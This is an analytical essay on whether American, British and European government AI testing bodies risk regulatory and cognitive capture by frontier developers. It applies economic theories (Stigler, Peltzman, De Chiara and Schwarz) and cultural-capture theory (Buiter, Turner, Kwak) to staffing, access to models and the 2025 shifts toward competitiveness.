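# Cognitive capture of government AI safety bodies: staffing, reliance on developers and the turn toward competitiveness

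## What capture means and which government bodies are in question

Since 2023, governments have set up a handful of small technical bodies to test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A few companies build these models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies, known as frontier developers, employ many of the specialists who know how to test a model, and the government bodies recruit from the industry. In the United States and Britain, government testers also need the developers' agreement to see a model before its release. This reliance on the industry for staff and access raises the question of whether the bodies can judge it independently.

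Since the 1950s, scholars of regulation have worried that arrangements of this kind can lead to capture, in which an agency that should serve the public comes to serve the industry instead. The worry became more pressing for AI in 2025, when the American and British bodies both dropped "safety" from their names and took on missions closer to national security and, in the American case especially, to the competitiveness of domestic companies. Years of closeness to the developers may have prepared the staff for that change, or elected governments may simply have ordered it.

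### The American, British and European bodies

The American body began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced it in early November 2023 as a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards laboratory. Its staff were to evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for testing them, and help the department carry out an executive order that President Biden had signed that week. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute remained. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI),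 a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

The executive branch did all this without an act of Congress. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had appropriated at most $10 million for fiscal 2026. Under a broader draft bill, the center would license private organizations that verify AI systems and could collect fees from them and from large developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives that draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, though its sponsors have tried to pass pieces of it separately.

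For now the center has no power to compel anyone. Its current mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" within the government. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations and helps industry write voluntary standards. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, left this unchanged. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this the most important clause. According to an analysis at the legal site Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a regime without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one.

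The government as a whole has more power than its testing center. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration will regulate AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies' affairs without clear rules. The order had also called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Officials reportedly finished it in August, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is voluntary in name only. That claim is hard to check because the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who may read it. Even if the framework amounts to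 licensing, the testing center has gained no statutory power of its own.

The center has, however, moved closer to people who do have power, its political principals (the elected leaders and appointees who direct an agency). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would work under two White House officials, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to co-manage the center. A month later, an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the center had no permanent leader. Some critics in the story fear that the White House could mute findings in deference to the industry. Others think that being close to the president might bring the center prominence and money.

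The British body began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023. That November, the government made it the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, under a Labour government. Ministers created it without an Act of Parliament and said from the start that it was not a regulator. Its staff cannot require a company to hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine. Its budget is about eight times the American center's $10 million a year, according to the figures in the ABC News story.

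The European AI Office is a regulator in the ordinary sense. The European Commission set it up within its own administration by a decision of January 2024, and it enforces the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August of that year. Through the Office, the Commission may demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, with access to source code if necessary. It may also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine began only in August 2026, so the Office has had only months to use it.

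"Regulatory capture" therefore fits the European case as it stands but needs some adapting for the other two. American and British officials test models and advise their governments but don't issue licenses or fines, so a company has no rule of theirs to soften. It could instead influence their judgment about which risks to test for, how much time with a model to accept as enough, how to word a finding, whether to publish it, and what to tell ministers. This influence is harder to see than a dropped fine, because a cautious report may reflect either pressure from a developer or weak evidence.

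### What counts as capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) sought to set a stricter standard for claims of capture. They wrote after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when commentators across the political spectrum were blaming captured agencies, mostly on thin evidence. By their definition, capture occurs when an industry, through its own "intent and action," consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests, either in the law itself or in how officials apply it.

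Anyone who alleges capture then owes three pieces of proof:

- a "defeasible" model of the public interest, that is, an account specific enough for others to show that it is wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- action by the industry in deliberate pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An industry's gain from a policy is not enough to show capture, because bureaucratic drift, coincidence, error or a good policy that happens to suit the companies could produce the same result. A motive is not enough either, since every industry has one. Carpenter and Moss concede that they may miss real cases by insisting on intent, but they think false alarms are far more common.

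In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which oversaw the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" but satisfied the popular demand for it, and that as the commission aged it would lean increasingly toward the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss hold that it establishes only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted capture. By the same standard, an AI executive's praise for a government institute would not establish that the institute had been captured.

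Even a model of the public interest is hard to establish for the AI bodies. Critics can hold an ordinary agency to its statute, but the American and British institutes were created without one and have instead followed a series of instructions from ministers. In 2023 the American institute was to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust. In 2025 Lutnick told its successor to concentrate on "demonstrable risks," such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. By March 2026 the center's list of focus areas, in a presentation by NIST (2026), began with the adoption of AI throughout the American economy; secure deployment came fourth of five. The later instructions have as much legal standing as the earlier ones, so a critic who calls them a departure from the public interest has to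 argue the point on its merits, for instance by showing that the public faces severe risks that developers will not adequately test for on their own.

Capture can also be weak or strong. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the good that a regulation does, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* expresses this distinction mathematically. An uncaptured policy with benefits *B* and costs *K* is worth choosing if *B* − *K* is at least η, the smallest acceptable net benefit. If capture reduces the net benefit by *C*, it is strong when *B* − *K* − *C* falls below η.

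How far an industry has captured an agency is a separate matter from whether the agency is still worth having. The numbers below are invented and take η as zero. If the benefits are 10 and the costs 4, capture that destroys 5 units is pervasive but weak, because the public still gains 1. If the benefits are 5 and the costs 4, capture that destroys only 2 units is strong, because it leaves the public worse off. Moss and Carpenter nevertheless expect pervasive capture and strong capture to go together in practice, and they suspect that strong capture is quite rare.

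A testing institute is cheap but could still do net harm, because *C* can be large even when *K* is small. The public could end up worse protected than with no institute if ministers relax because the institute has looked at a model and raised no alarm, or if the existence of a friendly institute prevents the creation of one with real powers. This is roughly Olney's scenario. It remains a possibility, and demonstrating it would require evidence of what governments would otherwise have done.

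In the older account of capture, which the economist George Stigler made famous, companies acquire regulation and use it to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which companies make oversight less strict or less costly than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest. They believe that most of the plausible cases of recent decades are corrosive. Corrosive capture is also the more likely danger for bodies without licensing powers, since they are of limited use for shutting out competitors.

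The American center's ability to benefit developers is limited, but perhaps not zero. It also assesses foreign models, and in 2026 it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. An unfavorable official assessment of a foreign rival could help American developers sell their own products. It could equally be a sound warning about security, so the benefit to those developers doesn't by itself prove capture.

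### Influence, capture and an easier change of course

People who say the AI institutes are "captured" may mean that developers influenced the institutes, that developers captured them, or that capture made the later change of mission easier. These claims require quite different evidence.

Influence is the easiest to establish. It requires only evidence that officials did something differently because of a developer, such as dropping a test, rewording a report, or ranking one risk above another after working alongside company staff. Influence need not harm the public, and it can improve an institute's work, as when a developer points out a flaw in a test. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter discuss, argues that officials overseeing complex industries need specialized information from companies, so their decisions can seem to favor industry even when they are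 pursuing the public interest. He adds that the result may still be better than the available alternatives.

Showing capture rather than influence requires the full set of proofs, and most arguments about AI institutes will struggle to prove intent. Critics usually have cognitive capture in mind, in which officials adopt the aims and worldview of those they oversee without anyone paying or pressing them to. Even here, Carpenter and Moss count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and companies deliberately worked to bring it about for private benefit. Suppose an institute hires a researcher from a developer because hardly anyone else can do the job, and the researcher keeps the old employer's sense of which dangers are serious. Since no company planned this, it is influence, possibly harmful, but not capture under the strict definition.

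Without some test of intent, it is very hard to distinguish capture from honest error, or from a case in which the developers were right and the officials recognized it. One can fairly object that the public is no safer if the capture was unplanned. A shared outlook between officials and developers is worth documenting whether or not it later turns out to be capture.

The claim about the change of mission needs still more evidence, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. Its defenders have to show that the staff held an industry-friendly outlook before the change, and that with different staff the change would have come later, gone less far or met more resistance. The obvious rival explanation is that politicians ordered it. Two studies that Moss and Carpenter review show that politicians can influence how a regulator treats industry. Christopher Carrigan found that the Minerals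 Management Service, the offshore oil regulator widely cited as a model case of capture, owed part of its pro-industry slant to voters and to elected legislators, who had given it potentially incompatible aims. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably affected mine-safety enforcement, beyond the mining industry's own influence.

In the American AI case, this rival explanation starts out more plausible, because a commerce secretary who can remake an institute with a press statement does not need its staff to agree. Carpenter and Moss also think deregulation through electorally sanctioned channels is less likely to qualify as capture than deregulation that begins inside an agency. If developers did bring the change about, they may have persuaded the White House directly, in which case the outlook of the institute's staff made no difference. The claim of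 cognitive capture would be stronger if internal documents from before 2025 showed officials already arguing for the narrower mission, or if a comparable institute with few industry recruits had resisted a similar order. It would be weaker if staff had resigned in protest, or if records showed that staff from the companies had defended the old mission.

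## The economic theory: what an industry can gain from a public body

An official can serve an industry's interests without sharing its outlook, if the official benefits from doing so. This is economic capture, and it works through budgets, political support and future jobs. George Stigler, of the University of Chicago, set out the theory behind it in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the 1971 paper, though few serious discussions of capture now omit him.

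### A market for regulation

Stigler treated regulation as a good that industries demand and politicians supply. The state has one resource that even the mightiest company lacks, the lawful power to coerce, and an industry that can direct this power can raise its profits. As a rule, he argued, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought the same theory could explain them. He listed four things that an industry may want from the state:

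- Subsidies. American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments by 1968, which they could collect even if they carried no mail.
- Control over the entry of new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Stigler counted protective tariffs as a variant of this, since they keep out foreign producers.
- Power over substitutes and complements. Butter producers want the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.
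- Price-fixing. Where an industry has many firms, they can rarely hold to a common price unless the law enforces it.

Powerful industries seldom ask for cash, though it looks like the simplest of these benefits. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year. Half that sum in cash would have pleased the industry as much, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new company it attracted. The quota kept the gains among the existing refiners.

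Consumers put up with such a policy because each loses so little. Five billion dollars came to roughly $25 a year for each American, too little to make studying oil policy worthwhile. Voters also couldn't decide on the quotas alone, since elections are infrequent and cover hundreds of issues at once. A refiner had far more at stake, and so good reason to be well informed. Political parties need votes and money, and an organized industry can deliver both. Small groups also find it easier to stop members from leaving others to pay for lobbying, so Stigler conjectured that the more concentrated an industry is, the more it can spend on a campaign for legislation.

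He tested the theory on truck weight limits, which every state had by the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. He expected higher limits where many farmers owned trucks, where roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, because trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances. For four-wheel trucks, limits rose with all three factors, as he expected, and the factors together accounted for half the variation among 48 states. With the other factors held equal, a state whose average rail haul was 100 miles longer allowed about 2,900 pounds more. For six-wheel trucks, the factors accounted for only a quarter of the variation, and the estimate for road quality was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

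Only the railroad result points clearly to an industry using the law against a rival, since a state might raise its limits to help farmers or where roads were good simply because that was sensible. Texas and Louisiana provide clearer evidence, since both limited payloads to 14,000 pounds for trucks that served one railroad station, but to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the train.

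Stigler's other test, on occupational licensing, gave weaker results. Large occupations have more votes and urban ones are easier to organize, so both should have won licensing laws sooner. Across eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians, nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. Some of the others had the wrong sign, and he called the results "not robust." Licensed professions had higher incomes than unlicensed ones. Stigler assumed that this gap existed before licensing, but licensing itself may have raised incomes.

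### Why no industry gets everything

Another Chicago economist, Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned the argument into algebra and moderated its conclusion. His regulator tries to maximize a majority *M*:

*M* = *n* · *f* − (*N* − *n*) · *h*

Here *N* is the number of potential voters and *n* the number who benefit from a policy. A beneficiary supports the regulator with probability *f*, and anyone else opposes the regulator with probability *h*. Each extra dollar for the industry raises *f*, but it also raises *h*, because someone has to pay. The regulator stops giving the industry more when another dollar would lose as much support as it wins. The industry therefore gets less than a perfectly run private cartel would have secured. The regulator may also do best by treating members of the same group differently, subsidizing the price for some consumers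 and taxing some producers.

Peltzman later conceded that the theory does a poor job of explaining why regulation begins. In an essay for Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, he recalled that industries fought the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labor laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. Once the new agencies existed, the same industries usually had a prominent role in their work. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a former federal regulator, went further in ProMarket and called Stigler's central claim "a kind of fairy tale." In most of the cases Sunstein described, the companies had opposed the rules. On Peltzman's view, what developers have gained from the AI institutes since 2023 matters more to the question of capture than whether they welcomed them that year.

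### What a testing institute could offer developers

Frontier developers look like the kind of lobby Stigler thought effective. They are few and have a great deal at stake, while the people a dangerous model might hurt are many and mostly pay no attention to how governments test models. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, in which powerful organizations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper attributes this potential to technical complexity, high stakes and the concentration of power in a few companies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler's reasoning to technology law in general and expects the largest companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

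Both assume binding rules, however. The American and British institutes cannot make such rules, so they lack the resource on which Stigler built his theory. They could still be useful to developers, in ways that fit his list to varying degrees.

Help against foreign rivals fits the theory best, because it resembles a tariff. The theory predicts that American developers would welcome official warnings about Chinese models and ask for more. But a warning becomes a barrier to the market only if customers heed it or an agency with real powers acts on it.

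Technical standards could control entry in a similar way. A standard that requires tests only a large company can afford burdens smaller rivals more, even if its purpose is sincere. R Street, a think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists," named for the two groups that gained from bans on Sunday liquor sales. AI safety advocates are the Baptists, who want rules for moral reasons, and established companies would be the bootleggers, who profit from them. But the institutes' standards are voluntary, and they would shut out competitors only if a legislature, a court or a government purchasing office made them compulsory. Stigler's theory also allows for small companies to gain more than large ones. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the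 market.

A seal of approval is closer to a subsidy. The public pays for the testing, and the developer can tell customers that government experts have examined its model. Stigler's reasoning about cash subsidies implies that the seal is worth most when few developers can get it. An institute with a small staff can examine only a few models, which makes the seal scarce even if nobody planned it. If established developers lobbied against extending the tests to smaller companies, that would support the theory.

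A reason for governments to forgo binding law is the benefit that fits Stigler's theory worst. His industries want regulation, whereas here developers would be using mild oversight to avoid strict oversight. The 17 experts in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* worried mainly about this sort of outcome, in which industry influence leads to weak AI regulation or none. Stigler's account of politics still applies, since a small group with much to lose can block a law by the same means it would use to obtain one. But his list of benefits doesn't cover this case, which is better called corrosive capture, the loosening of oversight that Carpenter and Moss describe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulatory structures instead of seeking new barriers.

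In Stigler's theory, political parties sell these favors. A developer that wanted one would therefore go to ministers or the White House, who can grant it, and could ignore the institute's scientists. So the theory supports the rival explanation of the 2025 change of mission, that politicians ordered it, at least as well as it supports the explanation that closeness between staff and companies caused it. Another essay in ProMarket criticizes Stigler for treating the state as a single actor, and any account of the AI institutes has to distinguish the agency from the politicians who direct it.

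The theory also covers how staff are rewarded. Many economists had criticized the Interstate Commerce Commission for favoring the railroads, which Stigler thought was as pointless as criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. He wrote that to get a different commission, one would have to change its political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers."

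### What a future job is worth

Critics most often point to jobs as the reward. Officials leave a public body for the industry it oversees (the "revolving door"), and the prospect of such a job may affect their work before they leave.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official at a testing institute earns $180,000 a year and could earn $900,000 at a developer. The official is drafting a report on one of the developer's models. Nobody has offered or promised the official anything, but the official believes that softer wording would raise the chance of a job offer from 20% to 25%. Since the salary gap is $720,000, those five percentage points are worth 0.05 × $720,000, or $36,000, for every year the official would spend in the new job. That is a fifth of the official's current salary.

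Now suppose that the company prefers to hire people who find real flaws, because it wants to catch those in its own models before anyone else does. If a soft report makes the official look careless and lowers the chance of a job from 20% to 15%, softness costs the official $36,000 a year in expected pay, and the same salary gap encourages rigor. Both effects can also occur together. A severe but expert report might raise the chance by six percentage points because it shows skill and lower it by four because it annoys the company, which leaves severity worth $14,400 a year. A large pay gap therefore shows that officials may have a strong incentive, but not whether it favors soft or rigorous reports. The studies of actual job moves that De Chiara and Schwarz review include examples of both.

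In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) ask how a firm could convince officials that leniency will be rewarded when it cannot promise the reward in a contract. In their model, a firm wants approval for a product that is worth *G* to it. With probability *q* the product is unsafe and would do damage *D* to other people. They assume that *D* > *G* > *qD*, so a policymaker should forbid the product if there is evidence of danger and otherwise allow it. An official looks for this evidence and always finds it if the product is unsafe. With probability *η* the evidence is impossible to hide; otherwise the official can hide it at a personal cost *c*.

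If the firm and the agency deal with each other only once, the official reports honestly. By the time the official applies for a job, the report is finished and the firm has no reason to pay more than the going rate. Matters change if the firm will face a new official next year, and another the year after. Each can see how the firm treated lenient predecessors. If it ever fails to reward one, it saves a little money and gets only honest reports from then on. A sufficiently patient firm will keep its unspoken promise. The condition is

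*δ* ≥ *c* / [*q*(1 − *η*)*G* + *qηc*]

where *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the firm values next period's profit relative to this period's. With the values that De Chiara and Schwarz chose for their graphs (*q* = 0.5, *η* = 0.8, *c* = 0.5 and *G* = 20), the threshold is about 0.23, so even a rather impatient firm could keep the arrangement going.

Bribes work much worse in this model. A bribe has to stay secret, so the next official cannot tell whether the firm paid the last one, and the firm has no reputation to protect. A hire is public, and the firm can defend it in court as recognition of the person's skill. The parties never need to discuss the arrangement, so investigators may find no incriminating evidence.

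De Chiara and Schwarz suggest a conditional ban as a remedy, under which officials may join the industry only if they reported evidence of danger. This deters hidden deals and lets some expertise reach the private sector, which a blanket ban would not. But it also bars honest officials who happened to examine a safe product. It could also tempt a firm to neglect safety, since the firm could hire the official only after an unfavorable report.

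The result depends on several assumptions: repeated dealings, a patient firm, pay or job titles that later officials can observe, and evidence that an official can conceal but not invent. Some of these clearly hold for frontier developers, which release new models often and whose hiring of former officials is rarely secret. The AI institutes are a poor match in other respects. A favorable report does not give a developer permission to sell, so the company has less to gain from one than *G* suggests. Reports on AI models also tend to mix reassuring and worrying findings, which would make it hard to decide whom a conditional ban covers.

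Competition for staff also weakens the mechanism. In the model, a firm has to offer a lenient official more than other employers would. If a rival developer would pay our official $900,000 regardless of the report's findings, the official has very little to gain by pleasing the company under test. The danger returns if preferring lenient officials becomes the norm among all developers.

### How hiring from industry can weaken it

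Many staff of the AI institutes have moved in the opposite direction, from industry into government, through what is sometimes called the reverse revolving door. *Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) shows that an industry can lose influence, rather than gain it, when its people take government posts.

They begin with healthcare.gov, the American health insurance website, which crashed at its launch in October 2013. Of the 3.7 million people who tried to register in the first week, about 1% succeeded. President Obama turned to his chief technology officer, Todd Park, who had come from the technology industry. Critics had objected that such appointees might be biased, but the government needed their skills.

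In the model, the government and an interest group disagree about a policy's position but both value its quality. Quality is hard to produce, and the group already has the expertise. The group therefore offers the government a well-made policy whose position leans toward the group's own preference, and the government accepts because it could not do as well alone. Regulators are in much the same situation when they adopt an industry's draft rules because they lack the staff to write their own.

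When one of the group's experts joins the government, the government can produce a high-quality policy with fewer resources, and the group may need more. This gives the government a better alternative to the group's offer, so the group has to propose something closer to the government's position or give up trying to influence the policy. At an AI institute, the equivalent would be hiring someone from a developer who can design a test for dangerous abilities, so that the institute no longer has to accept the developer's own test.

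Hübert and colleagues also explain why someone who agrees with the industry might make the move even without extra pay. The expert loses on the policy's position but may gain more on its quality. As an invented example, suppose the government's ideal position is 0, the industry's is 3, and the loss from any policy is the square of its distance from the ideal. If the expert's move shifts the policy from 2 to 1.5, the expert's loss grows from 1 to 2.25. The move is still worthwhile if it improves the policy's quality by more than 1.25 on the same scale.

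For this to work, the government has to invest enough to make use of the expert. Otherwise the group keeps its bargaining power and the expert has no reason to leave. The British institute, with its much larger budget, comes closer to meeting this condition than the American center. The government must also have the final say over the policy, since the group makes concessions only because the government could reject its offer. If an institute only advises, ministers have to be willing to use its expertise against a developer's wishes. The result depends less on pay. When Hübert and colleagues let the group offer its expert more money to stay, the higher wage bill also pushed the group toward moderation.

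The model's most important assumption is that the recruit cannot change what the government wants. When Hübert and colleagues instead let the recruit pull the government's ideal position toward the industry's, without adding any capacity, the industry benefits from the recruit's move into government and the public almost always loses. They make no claim about how often recruits have this effect. Recruits to an AI institute could well improve its tests while also shifting its view of which risks deserve testing, and the net result would depend on which effect was larger. Economic theory explains little about how such a shift in aims would happen, which is the subject of the legal scholar James Kwak's work on cultural capture.

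## The cognitive theory: how officials come to share an industry's outlook

In August 2008, the economist Willem Buiter argued at a Federal Reserve conference that Wall Street had captured the Fed without bribing or threatening anyone. He called this "cognitive regulatory capture," in which officials internalize, "as if by osmosis," the "objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they oversee (quoted in Kwak 2014, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*).

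Buiter's evidence included the Fed's interest rate cut of three-quarters of a percentage point at an unscheduled meeting in January 2008, when the only fresh news he could find was a fall in share prices. He accepted that one such cut proves little, because falling shares make people poorer and can signal a recession, but he thought the Fed had repeatedly cut by more than those reasons justified. Economists later dated the start of a severe recession to December 2007, which makes the January cut look much less like a favor to Wall Street. At the Atlanta Fed's *2013 Financial Markets Conference* (2013), Buiter, by then chief economist of Citigroup, said that regulators take on the industry's views and fears through social and working contact, and lose some capacity for independent judgment.

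Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), used the phrase "cognitive capture" in 2010 for supervisors who solved problems together with a bank when they should have enforced the rules. A year earlier, in an interview with Prospect magazine, he had distinguished overt lobbying from "regulatory capture through the intellectual zeitgeist." He said people tend to assume that a very successful industry must be talking sense, and in Britain finance also paid a great deal of tax. This reinforced the political belief that the FSA should regulate for London's competitiveness as well as for prudence. The FSA did have to consider competitiveness, but Turner thought a regulator should be very wary of treating it as a major aim.

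Turner also described how such an outlook determines who bears the burden of proof. The FSA had assumed that it could not legitimately intervene until it identified a specific market failure, even if a bank's management was out of control. At an AI institute, the equivalent question is whether staff must show that a model is dangerous before they object to it, or whether the developer must show that it is safe. If staff assume that the burden is theirs, the developer starts every discussion with an advantage that nobody has had to justify.

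### Why money was not enough

Kwak begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees that she said broke California law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, Citibank then had to obey only the rules of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC, and Citibank won. In 2003 the OCC proposed to override more state laws. It received over 2,700 comment letters. The vast majority of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan, but the OCC kept the core of it.

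This seems to fit Stigler's theory, and Kwak agrees that the revolving door between banks and their regulators was "well-oiled." But freeing banks from fifty sets of fee limits might have made credit cheaper, so it was hard to show that the OCC had acted against the public interest, given what people could have known at the time. Kwak also told ProMarket that before the crisis many officials "probably sincerely believed" that deregulation was right. The hope of a job at a bank does much less to explain that belief than to explain why officials would go along with a policy they thought was wrong.

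Kwak argues that the two usual explanations of officials' decisions, economic capture and sincere judgment of the arguments, both assume that officials are rational. He proposes that people also adopt beliefs for reasons unrelated to evidence or gain, and that an industry can exploit this. He calls this process cultural capture. Buiter and Turner used the term cognitive capture for the shared outlook it is supposed to produce. Kwak does not claim that cultural capture always meets Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture. He also does not fully separate it from money, since an official who hopes to work for a bank will be more comfortable believing that free markets help ordinary people.

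### Group identity, status and relationships

People favor their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. In experiments that Kwak reviews, researchers sorted participants into groups at random or by a trivial trait. Participants then gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. People also like to behave as they think a member of their group should. An official who identifies as a steward of efficient markets will find the OCC's case on late fees more appealing than one who identifies as a defender of the "little guy," even if both want ordinary people to be better off.

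Before 2010 no federal agency's main job was to protect bank customers, so few people became bank regulators to do that. That year, a team setting up the new consumer bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the bank's regulator. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with recruits to the Environmental Protection Agency, who often arrive with strong views about protecting the environment.

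An evaluator who came to an AI institute from a developer's safety team might feel a similar kinship with former colleagues, and so trust their assurances over an outside critic's warnings. But the evaluator might instead identify with AI safety researchers as a profession, across companies, universities and governments. Such an evaluator could be tough on a company's executives but never question its safety team's assumptions, such as the belief that good enough testing makes it acceptable to build the next model.

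Status can sway officials who feel no such kinship. In one experiment, participants took a trivia quiz and the organizers named some of them "stars," in effect at random. In a bargaining game afterward, other players offered the stars more money. People also copy high-status people in matters unrelated to how they earned their status. Kwak cites a society where people listen to great turtle hunters on public affairs more than to anyone else. Status matters most where people find it hard to learn the truth for themselves.

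Bankers had wealth and glamour, and by the 1990s they also had Nobel laureates on their side. Regulators had to decide whether banks could use statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. The old rules treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The new models had famous economists behind them but little practical testing, and some regulators could not follow the mathematics. Staff at an AI institute would face much the same choice if a developer's scientists presented a new argument for a model's safety, based on experiments that few outsiders could repeat. The institute's own test might be crude and have well-known flaws. The developer's argument might be better or only more sophisticated, and the scientists' reputation would make it harder to tell which.

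Kwak's third mechanism is relationships, since officials care what the people they deal with think of them. One study found that supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues who could watch them from behind, unless the two rarely shared shifts. The financial blogger Steve Randy Waldman left a 2009 meeting at the Treasury with more sympathy for the officials there, and wrote: "I have been corrupted, a little." Kwak attended a similar meeting and reports that the only material benefit was cookies. In Waldman's case the officials had softened a critic, so the effect can also work for people outside industry. It favors whoever meets with officials most often. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the American derivatives regulator, estimated that large institutions and corporations accounted for more than 90% of 475 recent meetings.

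An AI tester's circle of contacts could be even narrower, since the tester may need the same few engineers at each new release to set up access and explain odd results. The tester might then hesitate to write something harsh, even without any threat from the company, because they will have to speak to those engineers again next month.

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where officials and industry representatives resemble each other and share many connections. He also expects it to matter more where the industry has high status, a social purpose that officials can believe in, and technically complex issues. Frontier AI fits this description well. Kwak told ProMarket that technology was a likely setting for cultural capture, because people see it as the future and find it hard to understand. But he added that technology companies often face organized opponents, as when telecom companies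 fought them over net neutrality, whereas almost nobody with influence had opposed the housing boom. Cultural capture at an AI institute is therefore plausible, but none of this is evidence that it has happened.

### When the industry holds the information

Officials who reject an industry's outlook may still reach its conclusions if they depend on the industry for information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes one way this happens in American environmental rulemaking. An agency must consider everything participants submit, and the law gives them no reason to be brief. Well-funded participants can therefore send letters, technical comments and petitions until the staff are overwhelmed and public interest groups can't afford to keep up. Those who can keep up then shape the rule.

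Wagner contrasts information capture with older ideas of capture, which depend on the "hearts, minds, and stamina" of officials. Information capture can work even on officials determined to resist it. It can also occur when the dominant companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone, in which case it wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test of intent.

The main problem for the American and British AI institutes is probably too little information, because a developer can decide what to show them. They don't make binding rules, so they are less likely to face a flood of comments. Suppose a tester concludes that a model poses little risk, but the developer has left a failed test out of its report. A tester who merely depended on the developer would change the conclusion on seeing the missing result, but one who shared the company's outlook might explain the result away, or might never have thought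 to ask for it. A legal right to the developer's data would solve the problem of dependence but do little about a shared outlook, which calls for staff with different backgrounds.

The two problems can also make each other worse. Officials who can't check a claim have to decide whom to trust, and according to Kwak, they are likely to trust people who resemble them, impress them or know them well.

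### Capture, ideology or a good argument

A critic can call any agreement between officials and an industry cognitive capture. Denials don't help the officials, since captured officials would deny it just as sincerely. Engstrom (2013) describes cognitive capture as a "creeping colonization of ideas," in which an industry "somehow" convinces regulators to think like it. The idea is difficult to apply mainly because "somehow" doesn't explain how the regulators are convinced. Companies also convince regulators with evidence, and sometimes the companies are right, as Wall Street may have been about interest rates in January 2008.

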